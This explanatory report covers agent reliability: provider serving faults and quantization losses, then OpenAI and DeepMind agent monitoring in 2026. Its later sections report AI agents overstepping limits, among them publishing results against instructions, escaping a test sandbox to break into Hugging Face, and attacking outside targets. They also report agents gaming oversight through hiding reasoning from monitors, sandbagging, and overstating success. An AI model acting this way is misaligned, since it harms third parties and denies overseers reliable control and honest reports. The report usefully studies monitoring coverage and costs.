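When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model, and the results vary. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that its model Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across providers. Moonshot's test sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test then compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, both when the model makes them and how it writes them.

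vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the difference can be. An engineer ran the published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and sent about 4,000 requests.

| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, before repairs | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM had dropped the setting for this marker as a security precaution because the model's files didn't declare it explicitly. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt and discarded usable tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format.

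The repairs changed only how the software wrote prompts and read replies. About a quarter of the calls were still invalid afterwards, often because the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this by letting the model generate only the names of tools on offer. (The table uses the figures from vLLM's final results, though the article's text gives 971 valid calls.)

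Moonshot has a commercial interest in showing that its own service works best, and its test uses that service as the standard. But the vLLM engineer's results support Moonshot's main claim, since he started with the same weights and found specific faults. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also traces many of the poor scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, which an operator can correct without new software.

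### Lower numerical precision on long tasks

Some providers lower precision on purpose to save memory and time. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and quantization rounds them to fewer bits. Short tests often show almost no loss at 4 bits.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemma-4-31B at 16 bits and at 4 bits on τ²-bench, which uses simulated customers. At 4 bits, the model's score on telephone-support tasks fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, while the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run, and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores grew from 1.3 percentage points to 16.7.

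Quantized models mostly repeated mistakes they already made at full precision. Error rates rose clearly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task type. The newer Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made such mistakes at 16 bits, showed no clear change. At 8 bits, no model scored significantly worse. Asking the agent to diagnose each failed call and try again removed the damage, so in this case a change of prompt could replace higher precision.

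*Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) found a much larger loss at 8 bits than Jang and colleagues did. Quantization raised speed by 45% but cut the success rate from 88.2% to 61.7%. Generating text took 30 seconds instead of 45, but recovering from errors took 55 seconds instead of 5, so the quantized model took longer overall. The results probably differ because *Towards Efficient Agents* also rounded the intermediate results of each calculation, which Jang and colleagues kept at 16 bits. Its success rates are also far higher than those McFadyen and colleagues measured with newer models on the same benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, so it may define success differently.

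Quantizing a model below 4 bits causes losses that are clear on long tasks but barely visible on short ones. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take about 150 tool calls. One published 3-bit version scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, close to the 16-bit version's 97.7%, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the 16-bit version. If a single bad step ruins a run, an extra error in 0.3% of steps would be enough to cause that loss.

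| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to 16 bits | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, relative to 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

NariQ is Kim's own method. Developers usually adjust a quantized model to match the original on ordinary web text. Kim instead used records of agent sessions and counted only the tokens the model had written. The three NariQ rows come from a different test setup than the others, with one attempt at each DeepSWE task, so the scores above 100% could be due to chance.

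If the result holds for other models, it matters a lot to anyone running models with limited memory. At 2.5 bits per weight, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 8.4 gigabytes, about as much as a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

### What the repairs cost

Sending requests to the right server and giving the model a complete prompt add no computation per token. Anthropic says its exact method for choosing tokens adds only a minor amount. A larger model needs more computation for every token.

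Checking for faults also takes much less computation than training. Moonshot's full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Even if every processor performed 10^14 operations per second, the tests would use about a thousandth of the computation needed to increase the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2 to 4 trillion tokens. But a provider has to repeat the tests whenever it changes its software or hardware.

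Full repeatability is more expensive. A 34% overhead raises the cost per token about as much as using a model a third larger. An operator could avoid most of this cost by using the repeatable version only for tests, but the tests would then run different code from what customers use.

Engineers' time may be the largest expense, but none of these companies gives a figure for it. OpenAI had a group of engineers work only on Codex for a week and sorted through more than 100 user reports a day. Anthropic corrected the routing error about a month after it first appeared.

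A stronger model can make up for some serving faults because it recovers from more of its mistakes, but it can't make up for a prompt that lacks the cue to reply. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, made about a sixth as many valid tool calls on the unrepaired serving software as on Moonshot's own.

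## Monitoring agents while they run: OpenAI's long-running models in 2026

Even when the servers work correctly, an agent can make mistakes or do things that nobody asked for. A monitor that reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, can catch some of this during the run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used monitoring to bring back a model that had acted outside its instructions. The same summer, other OpenAI agents attacked another company during tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover.

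### What a monitor adds to a run

Unlike a verifier of finished answers, a monitor can catch an error before later steps build on it. Let e be the error rate per step, c the share of errors the monitor catches, and q the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. The rate of unrepaired errors is then

e × (1 − c × q)

The table assumes an error rate of 1% and a monitor that catches 90% of errors, so the remaining rate is e(1 − 0.9q).

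| Caught errors that the agent repairs | Remaining error rate | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.10% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 80% | 0.28% | 247 steps | 76% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 126 steps | 58% |
| 0% | 1.00% | 69 steps | 37% |

Repairing every caught error helps as much as cutting the model's error rate to a tenth. If the agent repairs only half of the caught errors, its horizon is less than a fifth as long as it would be with perfect repair.

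A monitor is useful even if it can only stop runs. Without one, 37% of 100-step runs finish correctly and 63% finish with an unnoticed error. If the monitor stops each run at the first error it catches, 37% still finish correctly, 60% are stopped, and only 4% finish with an unnoticed error. A person can take over the stopped runs, and about 90% of the finished ones are correct.

### The model that OpenAI paused and restored

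OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way to proceed. During limited internal use, it took actions that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't tested for.

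In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only in the company's chat system, but the model also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and a series of later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it. A monitor that raised the alarm after publication couldn't have undone the disclosure.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Many existing controls checked one action at a time and allowed it, blocked it or asked the user. In a long run, every action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. The new monitor therefore evaluates the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

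To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives no detection rate, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action in each replay. One of the misses, a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, may have been minor only because it timed out before taking effect.

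OpenAI then restored limited access, and in the following weeks it observed no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This can't be attributed to the monitor alone, because OpenAI had also turned the earlier incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, a known weakness. Still, although the model was capable enough to solve an open mathematical problem before the pause, OpenAI let employees use it again only after adding these safeguards.

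### Coverage, detection and response

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for monitoring its internal agents. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) names three measures of such a system: coverage (the share of agent activity it monitors), recall (the share of misbehavior it catches) and time to response. A weakness in any one limits the whole system. If a company monitors 90% of activity, catches 90% of the misbehavior there and responds in time to 90% of the cases it catches, it stops about 73% of the misbehavior.

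In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack exposed failures in monitoring coverage and in response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning of many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of these evaluations.

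OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behavior. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects more generally that a monitor that can detect misbehavior in one run may still fail to raise useful alerts across millions of runs.

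OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that this alert didn't stop the evaluation. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, about a week after the breach. Better detection would have helped little in June, because the company already had an alert and didn't act on it effectively.

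OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitors for all runs in which they use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 more actions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

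Under DeepMind's plan, reviewers can check low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but a system must block high-risk ones before they happen. The plan treats agents much as a company would treat employees who might turn against it. It sets four levels of detection, based on how well a model can hide what it is doing, and three levels of response, based on how much damage the model could do. It covers loss of control, sabotage of work and direct harm, such as the destruction of critical systems (Fortune, 2026).

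DeepMind's prototype monitor reviewed a million coding-agent tasks after the fact. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood the user or were too eager to finish. The results helped DeepMind build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. This monitor looks for problems such as unintentional data deletion. A monitor built for security can therefore also catch the ordinary errors that make an agent undependable.

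Other safeguards can prevent some of these incidents with far fewer resources. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffold made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The choice of tasks also mattered. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible.

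### False alarms and the cost of review

A monitor that can pause a run will sometimes pause one that is going well. If it raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run of n actions is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of actions, it interrupts 10% of clean 100-action runs and 63% of clean 1,000-action runs. To interrupt only 5% of the longer runs, it could raise at most one false alarm in about 19,500 actions. This calculation treats false alarms as independent. If they cluster in a few unusual runs, they interrupt fewer runs.

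A user at the screen can quickly dismiss an interruption, but an agent interrupted overnight may have to wait until morning. OpenAI made the first version of its sequence monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

When misbehavior is rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false alarms. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would on average catch nine of the ten harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 84 hours to check them all.

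OpenAI has published flag rates from a large simulation. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of its coding agent Codex, had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new final turn, and simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitor then rated each turn's severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Severity of the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
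| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3, such as deleting cloud data without approval | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | none | none |

The workload for human reviewers depends heavily on how severe a flag must be before they check it. At five minutes per flag, one person could check Astra's 34 severe flags in under three hours, while the roughly 7,400 minor ones would take more than 600 hours. But the minor flags include false reports of success, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the agent's work.

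IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that no real conversation had reached the highest severity level. This is reassuring if the monitor works, but it also means that OpenAI has to use artificial examples to test whether the monitor detects the worst behavior.

Automated monitoring also uses computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computation needed to monitor all of Astra's tool use outside the company as "significant" but gives no figure. The amount depends partly on how the monitor reads a run. If each of 1,000 actions adds 500 tokens, the full record is 500,000 tokens long. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every action reads about 250 million tokens, roughly 500 times as many as one that keeps its earlier computation.

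*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the compute overhead of a related kind of check, classifiers that look for policy violations in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. A light check now runs on all output, and the full check runs only on what the light one flags. For example, if the light check uses 0.5% of the agent's computation, running the full check on everything would use 20%, and 2.5% of the traffic is flagged, the total overhead is 1%. The drawback is that a problem is caught only if both checks detect it. If each independently detects 95% of problems, together they catch about 90%.

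Human review is harder to scale than automated classifiers. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where 71% of analysts in monitoring centers report burnout and many alerts are false. Reviewers also need to know banking to judge an agent's decision about a bank customer. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents closely and logging much less for an agent that summarizes meetings. They also respond to the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions work for failures someone has predicted, but that monitoring is needed to catch the rest.

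Inadequate monitoring can also delay training. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, partly to expand monitoring and improve isolation.

### GPT-6 Astra is better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at actions and results. If an agent deletes a file, for example, its reasoning can show whether it misunderstood the request or was hiding a mistake. OpenAI tries not to train directly on the reasoning, because a model that learns to make its reasoning look good may stop revealing its real reasons.

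When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI compared monitors that see only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehavior than that of earlier models. Telling Astra about a reasoning monitor could make it write much less, which sometimes allowed it to escape detection. It could also underperform on a test without being noticed when instructed to do so.

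Forkast, a news site, gives figures from the system card. Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for Sol. When the researchers told Astra to evade oversight, monitors that saw only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the misbehavior. In the formula above, catching 11% of errors and repairing all of those would extend a 69-step horizon to only about 78 steps. This estimate would be too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a date, because the agent isn't trying to hide them.

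Earlier research by OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk yet, partly because that control decreased with further training. In Astra, however, it increased during reinforcement learning. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

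The cause of the increase in control is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design lets it do part of its reasoning without words, and that OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain the increase. It found that the increase coincided with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning.

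These results complicate the encouraging finding from the Codex simulation. The monitor there judged misbehavior from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Astra received 47% as many severe flags as Sol. If the monitor caught 47% as large a share of Astra's misbehavior as of Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

Other evidence makes it likely that at least some of the improvement is real. OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces, where it measured unwanted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data.

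| Unwanted outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions for when the agent should ask the user before acting. It cut Sol's rate by more than half with almost no extra computation, but it requires a user who can answer. Switching to Astra cut the rate by 82% even without the policy. Adding the policy to Astra made little further difference, much as voting helps less when a model is already accurate.

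### Wider use and the limits of monitoring

Monitoring has allowed OpenAI to use agents that it wasn't willing to run just because they were capable. It restored the long-running model under supervision and released Astra with all tool use monitored. On September 29, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI still calls alignment the main protection, with "no substitute", and monitoring an additional layer. It doesn't claim that monitoring makes a badly behaved model safe to release.

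Some of the people who build these monitors are worried. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, wrote that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now" and that he was deeply worried by its decline. According to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, fears that Astra is deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI admits in the system card that it probably could not catch such behavior. If future models continue the trend, the company expects to become much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehavior.

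The danger depends on the type of failure. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognize many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. It is much harder to tell whether quietly poor work is deliberate or an honest mistake. If a task has a good verifier, an operator can reject poor work whatever its cause, but research and other open-ended tasks often lack one. In its plan, DeepMind anticipates that models will learn to hide their reasoning, and proposes analyzing their behavior and possibly their internal computations instead. OpenAI is investigating similar methods.

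OpenAI reports that Astra still overreached on rare occasions in the Codex simulation, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. Monitoring would be a poor remedy for a model that overreached often, because every correct alarm leaves a task unfinished.

Clearer limits greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks on targets outside its task in a test by the AI Security Institute, described in the system card. The institute gave the model difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Under the vaguer instructions, a monitor that caught 90% of the attacks would have had to stop almost 11% of runs and would still have missed attacks in 1.2%. Astra often considered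 that the environment might be simulated, so its behavior on real systems could differ.
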